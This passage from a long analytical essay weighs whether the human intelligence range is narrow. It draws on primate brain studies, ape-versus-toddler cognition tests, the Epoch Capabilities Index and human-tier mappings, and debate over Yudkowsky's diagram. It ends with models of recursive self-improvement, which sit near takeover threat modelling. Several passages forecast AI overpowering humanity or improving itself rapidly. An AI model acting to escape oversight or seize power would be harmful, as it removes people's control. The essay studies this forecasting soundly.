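| Human | 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but only twice as many in the cortex. The step from macaque to chimpanzee is a larger multiplication on both counts, at 4.4 times for the whole brain and at least 2.7 times for the cortex. Yudkowsky's side can use these ratios to argue that similar increases in brain size can have very different effects. Astral Codex Ten describes the two steps as roughly equal multiplications, the first with dull results and the second producing a species that conquered the world. By subtraction, however, the step to humans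 is larger, since humans have 58 billion more neurons than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees have only about 22 billion more than macaques. Comparisons of the encephalization quotient also depend on whether one divides or subtracts.

Differences between people also make neuron counts look like a poor explanation of human power. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies of the cortex, which found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Within each study, some people had at least twice as many neurons as others, a difference as large as the average one between humans and chimpanzees. The lowest human figure, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for chimpanzees. Much of this variation could come from counting methods, since the studies' averages also differ by a factor of two. But if the number of cortical neurons explained the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, these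 studies would imply an extremely wide range of ability among humans.

The changes in development that made the human brain bigger may have been small. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* describes an experiment in which researchers grew brain tissue from human and chimpanzee cells. One phase in the division of neuron-producing cells lasted nearly five hours longer in the human tissue. The paper suggests that slight changes in how genes are regulated could account for much of the extra size.

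Human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size, though. BBC Science Focus' *We've finally discovered how your brain differs from a chimp's* describes a study that used scans to map connections between brain regions and found more of them in the human prefrontal cortex than in the other species it examined. The article argues that comparing size and neuron number misses how brains are organised. So the human brain may have some new design, but nobody knows how much of the difference in ability it explains.

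### Apes and two-year-olds

A more direct approach is to give apes and humans the same tests. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children about two and a half years old. They compared the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence with the cultural intelligence hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, humans differ mainly in social skills that develop early in childhood and let them learn from their group.

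*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) describes the battery's 16 tasks in detail. Some concerned the physical world. In these, for example, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups and rotated the tray, or put food out of reach beside a stick. The others concerned social skills, such as following a person's gaze, using a pointing gesture to find food, or copying a demonstration. In one social task, where the food was inside a tube, the apes bit the tube and tried to break it, while the children followed the experimenter's example, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

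The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did much better on most of the social ones. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) notes that the researchers deliberately chose children at an age when their physical skills match a chimpanzee's, so the physical result doesn't show that humans in general are no better than chimpanzees at physical tasks. The social result is more informative, because if humans differed only in having more of a single general ability, children who merely matched chimpanzees on physical tasks should have merely matched them on social tasks too.

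The social tests may have favored the children, who watched and followed adults of their own species, while the apes had to learn from humans. The children could also already speak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. Chimpanzees have since done better on other social tests. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* reports that they look toward the place where a person falsely believes an object to be, which suggests some understanding of what others think.

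Schmitt and colleagues gave the battery to 13 macaques and 5 baboons to test whether scores rise with brain size below the human level, and found that they mostly don't. The chimpanzees beat the macaques on spatial understanding and tool use but on none of the social tasks, even though a chimpanzee has over four times as many neurons. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either extra neurons add little ability below some threshold, or the battery misses what they add. Schmitt and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the results, because the original researchers designed the tests around human skills and may have missed real differences between other species.

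### Two kinds of jump

These experiments can't settle how humans became so powerful, but they fit the explanation that a person is only moderately better than a chimpanzee at solving problems alone but vastly better at learning from others. History fits it as well. People with brains like ours lived for more than a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or wrote. Since then, human power has grown enormously with little change in the brain, because each generation starts with what earlier ones discovered.

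The two explanations partly overlap. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared Sumatran orangutans, which are fairly sociable in the wild, with their more solitary Bornean relatives. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, even though both groups lived in zoos. The researchers propose that evolving to learn from others also improves learning alone. Human ancestors who became better at imitation may therefore also have become better thinkers. Even a cultural explanation has to account for the rare scientists who add far more to shared knowledge than anyone else.

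Still, the implications for AI depend heavily on which explanation is mostly right. If humans crossed a threshold in individual intelligence, they have some capacity for reasoning that chimpanzees lack, and a model could absorb every book ever written without acquiring it. A larger model or a better design might then cross the threshold without warning, and developers would see it suddenly solve problems unlike anything in its training. Steady improvement at familiar tasks would give them no reason to rule out such a jump.

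If the jump from chimpanzee to human was mainly cultural, AI has already made part of it. Our ancestors began with neither the skills to learn from a culture nor a culture worth learning from, and each had to grow before the other was much use. Language models had a huge body of human writing from the start, and developers have trained them to use it ever since, so less unused knowledge remains for a later model to exploit all at once. Human knowledge also grows only as fast as people add to it. This explanation therefore predicts fairly steady gains as models learn to use what people have written, and possibly slower gains once they run short of text.

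The 2025 supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book grants that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for humans, since AI had some of both from the start. But it suggests that AI may lack something else our ancestors had, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and may improve suddenly when somebody adds it.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects a related use of the analogy. Some people argue that training will create a learner inside the AI that improves much faster than training itself, just as evolution created humans, whose civilization then outpaced evolution. But genes carry almost nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so before culture, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Developers don't face that barrier in the same form, because they can save a trained model and build on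 it.

They haven't removed it completely, however. A deployed model that works out how to do something new doesn't necessarily keep the skill, let alone pass it to other models. If developers changed that, AI that already has human culture could begin to accumulate its own, which would be a further cultural jump. In Ngo's example, a skill reaches 20 people when copying is 95% reliable, but a computer can copy a file almost perfectly to as many machines as its owner can afford. Developers could watch for this jump more easily than for a general resemblance to a chimpanzee, because they can test whether a system keeps what it learns and whether other systems improve as a result.

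## Language models measured against human test-takers

Esther Herrmann's team could compare apes with toddlers because they all took the same tests. Language models from different years mostly haven't taken the same tests, because researchers switch to harder benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks) once the best models get nearly everything right. A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 may therefore be useless for comparing those of 2026. People have also taken only some of the tests that models take.

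### One scale from many tests

Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind proposed a solution in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Their method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. It predicts a model's score from the distance between them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The number *a* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, whatever *a* is. A computer adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

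Suppose *a* is 1 and an old model scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a medium one (the scores here are invented). The formula places the model one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the medium one. A new model scores 73% on the medium benchmark and 27% on a hard one, so it is two units above the old model and one below the hard benchmark. A third model that took only the hard benchmark could then also be placed on the scale, even though it shares no test with the old model.

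Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that a benchmark counts as difficult if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on difficult benchmarks, so nobody has to decide which benchmarks are hard.

Epoch AI sets its index, the published version of the scale, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the index. That would give the intelligence scale the unit that Yudkowsky's diagrams lacked, at least for language models. But the unit depends on what one wants to measure. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. The same models therefore seem to improve steadily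 on the index but at an accelerating rate in task length.

### Where people fall on the scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (2026) added people to the scale. It collected published human scores on the benchmarks, sorted the test-takers into tiers, and treated each tier as another model. GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the paper's scale, which uses smaller numbers than Epoch's index.

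| Human tier | Who belongs to it | Capability | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | Highly educated people outside their own field | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert | Specialists, usually with a PhD | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | Several experts' combined results | 2.97 | No date given |
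| Top performer | The best individual test-takers | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

The dates come from a straight line through the three best models at each point in time. The line rises by about 0.8 units a year, and if that trend continues, AI will have taken four years and ten months to get from the average human to the top performer. That is much less than the decades it took in chess and Go, but much more than the days or months that people often read into Yudkowsky's diagram. The estimate also leaves out part of the human range. Its lowest tier is the average person, well above the village idiot, and its highest is people who are very good at tests, a different skill from the one Einstein is known for.

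The projection's 95% interval is May 2027 to March 2028, but this doesn't account for any error in the position of the top-performer tier. That position could easily be wrong, because it depends on two scores of 90%, one by a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad on a set of hard maths problems, and the other by a top player on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. If the tier belongs half a unit higher, AI will reach it about seven months later.

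The other tiers have little more data. Most have two to four scores, from studies with different time limits, payments and access to tools. One score for skilled generalists comes from a single doctoral student in computer science. One score for the committee of experts is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other, which doesn't measure how well they would do on the test. The labels are also a matter of judgement. When the same researchers updated their data later in 2026, they moved the Olympiad medallist from the top performers to the domain experts.

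The choice of benchmarks caused a bigger problem. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab left out eight of its 38 benchmarks, including the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, because they are easy for people but have been hard for AI. When the researchers put them back, average people ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts.

The scale ranked some groups of experts below the average human because it infers difficulty mainly from the questions AI gets wrong. Nine ordinary people averaged 84% on SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning questions that models used to get wrong, so the scale gives them a lot of credit. Experts rarely take such tests. They mostly take tests like GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions on which specialists score 70% to 81%. The researchers tried to fill the gap by assuming that experts would score 100% wherever average people scored above 90%. Most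 of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, who still ranked too high because nobody had measured average people on the hard tests.

Part of the problem is missing data, which testing more people would fix. The rest is the philosophers' objection to a single scale, which is that the choice of tests determines who ranks higher. The researchers left out the tests on which AI is weakest compared with people, and this made AI look more advanced than it would on a broader set. They acknowledge that their results, including the estimate of "almost five years", apply only to technical and scientific questions.

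### Epoch's index in late 2026

Two models scored on both scales give a rough conversion from these tiers to Epoch's index. Claude 3 Opus scores 1.54 on the human-tier scale, just above the skilled generalist, and 126.5 on the index. GPT-5 scores 2.81 and 150, so one unit on the human-tier scale is worth about 18.5 index points. That puts domain experts at about 145, committees of experts at 153 and top performers at 182. The conversion can't be exact, because the two scales use somewhat different benchmarks.

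According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and at 14 points a year the best score would rise from 166 to 182 in about fourteen months, close to the projected date of October 2027. The strongest model in the data behind that projection was GPT-5, so AI has stayed near the projected line for a year since. This somewhat supports the slope of the line, but not where it places the top performers.

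A newer score may be well above the line. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, gives 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The Epoch report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) confirms that these two models top the index, and Zvi describes them as level in *AI #195*. But the figure of 174 comes from Globaia alone, so it is provisional until it can be compared with Epoch's own number.

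If it is right, the index gained 8 points in about two months, compared with two or three at the usual pace. Some of that gain may come from recalculation, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds models or benchmarks. Globaia lists GPT-4 at 122, while an Epoch table that ran to August listed it at 126. The scores of 130 and 150 stay fixed, so a new fit that moves the weak models down may also move the strong ones up. If all 8 points are real progress and the pace then returns to normal, AI will reach the top performers around June 2027.

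AI has also advanced less evenly than the straight line suggests. In Epoch's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, almost the same as Claude 3 Opus a year later. GPT-4 therefore reached about the skilled generalist's level eleven months before the line's date for that tier, and only three months after its date for the average human. Its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, so it may have been somewhat below the skilled generalist's level. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 then led the index for roughly a year, longer than any model since. Someone watching in 2023 would have seen a large jump and then a long pause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024.

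Outscoring people on these tests does not show that AI can do their jobs. One reader of the human-tier analysis objected that average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The researchers replied that they had measured accuracy on well-defined questions, and that real work involves ambiguity, social context and long stretches of effort that benchmarks leave out. Hong has since reported that Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work and none met the standard it expects of an employee, although the rough conversion above places the best of them far beyond a committee of experts.

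### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 the researchers who had added the human tiers published a version in which every test-taker has four abilities. This allowed them to put the puzzles and common-sense tests back in. The expected score is now

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

Here each θ is one of the test-taker's abilities, and each w is the weight the benchmark gives to that ability. d is the difficulty, g is the score from pure guessing, and S is the same S-shaped curve as before. On a test with four choices per question, g is 25%, and a test-taker whose weighted abilities add up to the difficulty should score 62.5%. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all the relevant abilities at once, but the calculation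 did not converge.

Even in the simpler version, many different sets of abilities explain the data equally well, because the data contain only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for each test-taker. The researchers therefore added two assumptions. The first is that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and committees at least as good as their members. The second is that a new model is probably better than the previous one in its family. The first assumption prevents average people from ranking above experts, so the sensible order of the human tiers is built in and no longer tests the method.

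The four-ability version was much better than a one-ability version at predicting scores that the researchers had held back. This is good evidence that a single number leaves out something important about how people and models differ. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most.

| Ability | Typical tests | Position of the best models, late August 2026 | Projection |
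|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Abstract visual puzzles | Probably above the average human | Domain expert in spring 2027, top performer in mid-2028 |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as changing a large program | About level with the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Exam questions in science, research-level maths | Probably above every tier | None left to pass |
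| Legacy question answering | Older reading and common-sense tests | Unknown, because nobody has run these tests on recent models | None |

These results come from six of the researchers' ten runs of the calculation. The other four fit the scores just as well but placed people at different points on the scale. In those four runs, the best models are still below the average human in fluid intelligence but are about to pass every tier in agentic capabilities. Some projected dates differ by years between the two groups of runs. Even within the six runs that agree, the 95% intervals extend as far as 2035. The data on people, especially on long tasks, are too limited to show which group is right.

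The science result is probably the least meaningful, though it looks the most impressive. On WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons, people with a relevant PhD scored 43% in chemistry and the best model scored 81%. In biology, the figures were about 61% and 88%. A chemist knows one part of chemistry very well, but the questions cover the whole field, so a model that has learned from the whole literature has a large advantage. The researchers themselves think these tests reward breadth of recall more than research ability.

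The two versions of the formula also disagree about when AI reached expert level in science. In the four-ability version, every model since 2023 is above every human tier in science. In the one-ability version, which also uses GPQA Diamond, domain experts stay ahead until May 2025. Since adding three abilities to the formula moves the date by well over a year, we can't learn much from these scores about how long AI took to reach expert level.

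### Virologists and unfamiliar games

Some tests compare AI with people directly, without a formula for combining results from several tests. The Virology Capabilities Test measures the share of expert virologists that each model beats on questions about practical laboratory problems. GPT-4 Turbo beat 43% of them, and OpenAI's o3 beat 94% in April 2025.

A commenter in an online discussion converted these shares into standard deviations, the usual measure of how spread out people's results are. On a bell curve, GPT-4 Turbo is 0.18 standard deviations below the average expert and o3 is 1.55 above. Using these two models and four in between, the commenter got a rate of about 0.9 standard deviations a year. The calculation dates GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023, but OpenAI released it that November. With the later date, the rate between the first and last models is about 1.2 standard deviations a year.

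At these rates, AI would take between three and four and a half years to go from two standard deviations below the average expert to two above, a range that includes about 95% of experts if their scores follow a bell curve. That is a long time to cross the range of a group as small and highly trained as virologists, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that the human range is tiny. The commenter also extended the line to six standard deviations above the average expert, which it would reach around 2030. Only about one person in a billion is that far above average on a bell curve, so comparing a model with virologists couldn't show whether it had reached that level.

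Progress has been much faster on a test that people find easy. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out while playing. People can solve all of them, but the best model at the time scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, on 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's working notes.

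Most of that rise took place below the human range, so it isn't a crossing time in the sense used for chess or virology. It still matters for warning, because anyone reassured in March by AI's near-total failure at these games was relying on evidence that soon went out of date. The rise also came just after the four-ability projections, which assume that fluid intelligence keeps improving at its recent pace. Those projections may already be too slow, though developers may also have prepared for this particular kind of game.

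### The 2025 argument about the diagram

Readers of Yudkowsky saw early on that language models could test his diagram. In 2023 one of them suggested treating GPT-2, from 2019, as roughly a chimpanzee and GPT-4 as already above the village idiot. The reader reasoned that if AI had covered the long distance from chimpanzee to village idiot in four years, the short distance from there to Einstein should take a year at most. The reader found that very unlikely and asked whether Yudkowsky had been wrong.

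Others disputed the labels. One thought GPT-4 was far below a village idiot at most of what he uses his brain for, such as making long plans while moving a body through a complicated world. The reader answered that this was like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees, and that nobody who talked to both GPT-4 and the idiot would think the idiot was smarter. The labels are arbitrary, but if one accepts them, the projected date for top performers is more than four and a half years after GPT-4, so the second stretch is taking at least as long as the first. The second stretch should have been much shorter for the diagram to work as a timetable.

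Yudkowsky partly conceded the point. In a 2023 interview he said that GPT-4 was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. In 2025 a Twitter user wrote that the diagram with the tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the gap was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024.

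Seven per cent of 75 years is a little over five years, about the same as the estimate from the human tiers. Whether that is a small distance depends on the measure. Globaia reports that the computing used to train leading models has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate it grows about a thousandfold in five years, so almost all the computing ever used to train AI falls within those 7%, and by that measure the human range has taken nearly all of the effort. On a logarithmic scale the distance may still be small, because computers had already become a thousand times more powerful several times over since the 1950s. On either measure, the warning time is still about five years, however long AI researchers had been working before.

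Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had long regarded the diagram as the clearest example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Another commenter asked him for evidence, since the 2008 essay was about how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing about language models has shown that there isn't any. Shlegeris admitted that he had sloppily read the essay as a claim about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next, and said he agreed with its actual argument.

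Yudkowsky then told him there was no need to take anything back, and confirmed that he had been conceding he was wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. The modest claim about the room above Einstein therefore still stands, but Yudkowsky has given up the strong claim about speed, at least for the kind of AI that exists.

One commenter who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, remembered an even stronger claim, that AI would go from being almost incapable of intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months. The commenter said many of MIRI's other predictions made sense only if this was true. Someone else quoted the "weeks or hours" from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, though Yudkowsky was timing only the rise after AI could strongly improve itself. Years of useful but limited AI contradict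 the claim the first commenter remembered, but not Yudkowsky's estimate.

### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky also pointed out that he had won the one clear bet his peers had made against him on the subject. In 2021 Paul Christiano put the chance that AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at below 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at above 16%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores.

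Yudkowsky deserves some credit for this result, since he thought it at least twice as likely as Christiano did. It should therefore at least double an observer's odds in favour of his view over Christiano's, so an observer who started at even odds would end up at two to one or higher. Neither man, however, committed himself to the prediction that AI would probably succeed.

The bet was also about the speed of progress in mathematics, which can be fast whether the range of human ability is wide or narrow. Christiano underestimated what four years of development would achieve. A jump from poor school mathematics to gold within a few weeks would have been better evidence for a narrow range. One defender of the diagram came closer to arguing this. In this commenter's view, the best available language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and eight months later two had won gold. If AI reached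 Einstein's level within another couple of years, people might decide in hindsight that the diagram was right. That is possible, but only if they read the diagram as a forecast of how many years progress would take.

### Whether language models are a fair test

Other defenders accepted that language models have been slow to cross the human range but denied that this shows the range is wide. Their most common explanation was that these models learn by imitating people. A developer can collect an enormous amount of ordinary human writing from the internet, and a model trained on it quickly becomes roughly as capable as an ordinary human. Examples of brilliant thinking are much scarcer, so progress slows near human level as the examples run out. A machine that didn't depend on examples might pass human level without slowing.

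One commenter objected that progress hasn't slowed down, since the length of task that models can complete grew smoothly through the change from training larger models on more text to training models to reason. Epoch's index supports this, with reasoning models improving by 14 points a year and models without the extra reasoning by 6. The defender answered that the comparison should be with a single training run, which takes a model from random numbers to nearly human in a few months, while each further step needs new research. A third commenter suspected that the two agreed about the facts and were judging "sudden" over different lengths of time, which seems right. But chess programs took decades to cross the human range without imitating anyone, so imitation can't be the general reason why such crossings are slow.

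Another defence was that models make up for mediocre intelligence with vast knowledge. People still learn a new skill from far fewer examples than models do. If extra knowledge improves performance slowly and extra intelligence improves it quickly, then developers have used the slower method by adding knowledge, and the difference between a dull brain and a brilliant one may still be tiny. The results for the four abilities fit this explanation quite well, since models are furthest ahead where recall helps most and have been weaker on unfamiliar puzzles.

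A sceptic replied that few developers have tried to make game-playing programs learn from fewer games, because extra games are so easy to generate. The programs' networks are also perhaps a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than a human brain, and larger networks generally need fewer examples. So the programs' need for many examples doesn't show that they lack some special ingredient. The sceptic also doubted that intelligence exists apart from knowing how to solve many kinds of problem, and if it doesn't, the slow route is the only one.

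A 2023 comment offers an explanation that doesn't need this distinction. AI's performance on a task depends on its strengths when it is far below human level, but is limited by its weaknesses when it is near the top. Chess programs could spot short tactical tricks better than any human long before they beat the champion, because they were still poor at strategy. AI with very uneven abilities should therefore seem to slow down as it approaches the best humans, while AI with a more human-like mixture of abilities could pass through the same range faster.

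Some defenders also saw support for the diagram in the models themselves. Leading and second-rate models have much the same design, as Yudkowsky thought Einstein and the village idiot did, and small adjustments account for the differences. But Epoch AI scores Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 133 and GPT-5 at 150, a gap of more than a year at the recent pace of progress. Similar designs can evidently be that far apart in time, so the comparison supports Yudkowsky's claim about brains but weakens the conclusion people drew from it.

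The last defence is that language models aren't the kind of AI the diagram was about. Several commenters doubted that any language model was at the level of a village idiot, because these models lack whatever let humans transform the world. One still expected a true general AI to cross the human range almost at once. The tests described here can't rule that out. But anyone who takes this view can't rely on the warning the tests seem to offer, because a model could pass one human tier after another without getting any closer to the AI that matters.

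## Whether progress speeds up once AI does AI research

The narrow-range drawings leave a vast space beyond Einstein, which AI would need a long time to cross at a constant speed. Anyone who expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it within a few years must therefore expect progress to accelerate. The usual reason is that AI will take over the work of improving AI.

### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

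In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which contains his 1965 definition of the term, I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any person could, because designing machines is one of the activities at which it would surpass people. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

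Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a machine at level 100 designs one at 110, which designs one at 115, which designs one at 117.5, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said, but none reaches 120. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to "unquestionably" because new ideas may get harder to find and research may run short of something other than intelligence.

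Bostrom put the general relationship into an equation, which *Superintelligence 6* explains:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As AI takes over more of the research, optimization power rises with the AI's own level, which is Good's point. But if recalcitrance rises just as quickly, the speed of progress stays the same. The equation doesn't specify how recalcitrance changes, so it can describe an explosion or a standstill.

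### From 100 to 1,000

On the illustrative narrow scale, Einstein is at 100 and AI gains 4 points a year. Put vastly superhuman AI at 1,000, which is as much an invention as the other marks, and let the speed depend on the level AI has already reached:

speed = 4 × (level / 100)^p points a year

| p | Effect on speed when the level doubles | Time from 100 to 1,000 | Of which from 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
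| 0 | None | 225 years | 125 years |
| ½ | 41% faster | 108 years | 46 years |
| 1 | Twice as fast | 58 years | 17 years |
| 2 | Four times as fast | 22.5 years | 2.5 years |

When p is 2, the level grows without limit as the end of year 25 approaches. AI reaches 10,000 three months before then and a million less than a day before. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, argues that no real growth rate can become infinite, so something would have to stop this. It also points out that exponential growth, where p is 1, need not feel like an explosion. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't suddenly make its owner rich. When p is 1, AI in the example grows 4% a year and still takes 58 years.

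Each value of p corresponds to a belief about research. If p is 0, any help from smarter AI only just makes up for the growing difficulty of the work. If p is ½, AI helps, but each 1% of improvement takes longer than the last. If p is 1, each 1% takes the same time. The philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", quoted in the discussion post *Why AI may not foom*, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This leads to the case where p is 1.

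To get to 2, something else has to improve as well. The post describes a machine with cognitive ability and knowledge about how to improve itself, each growing in proportion to the product of the two. If both double, they grow four times as fast. The various starting values tried in the post led to a sudden and extremely sharp takeoff.

Having AI do all the research doesn't guarantee any of these outcomes. If effort grew in proportion to the AI's level but difficulty grew with the square of that level, going from level 100 to level 1,000 would take more than 1,200 years.

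The value of p also depends on the scale's unit, which is as arbitrary here as it was in the original diagrams. If each mark instead stood for a tenfold increase, Einstein would be at 2 and the vastly superhuman machine at 3. AI that grew exponentially on the old scale would move at a constant speed on the new one, but would still take 58 years.

### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and his co-authors, all economists, largely avoid this problem by starting from algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. Efficiency rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level of capability. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

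Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they also make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. The economists combine both effects into one elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1%. It plays the same role as p. If it is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of researchers and computers, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. If it is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls and the acceleration fades. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, where the product doesn't do the research, the elasticity is well below 1.

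To estimate the strength of the loop for AI, they rearrange the condition into a product of three terms:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1

The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third term is about 6.5, which makes a tripling of efficiency worth about 7 points on the index. The middle term must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

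The evidence for the middle term is thin. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, below the threshold. At 15% per point, the engineers would have been more than nine times as productive.

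A different input can easily reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate in which algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, which 9% would pass. On the other hand, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and engineers' work is only part of what research requires. But they expect the effect to grow, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. An average over 16 points may hide how much the latest few contributed. Two of the economists, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), wrote in a note also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

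The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more confident that an intelligence explosion won't happen soon. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the economists' main figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough. In their formula, a loop as weak as Naam's would mean AI has made researchers only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, instead of four times. So the two estimates could differ mainly because Naam and the economists assume different amounts of help from AI.

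Most of the evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from asking people. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by a factor of three. METR expects speed to overstate value, presumably because AI also lets people quickly do more tasks that aren't worth much. It also has doubts about the size of the reported gains.

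Counting output has similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. An OpenAI chart reproduced in Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI there rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. That suggests researchers find AI useful, but it measures cost.

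### What AI contributed in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Naam notes that in the same data AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

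The share of tasks Claude does is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If Claude finished its 26% of tasks instantly and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic would do only about 35% more research. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

Naam relies most on figures that OpenAI published about its own research. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of tasks without human help even when a person would have needed less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80% of the time at a task length of about 15 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch's index would suggest a length of about four hours, 16 times longer. July's results were no better than the average for the year so far.

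Naam acknowledges that OpenAI's tasks differ from the benchmark's, but his comparison is still good evidence that AI couldn't run a research programme alone in mid-2026. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes may still save a researcher most of the day.

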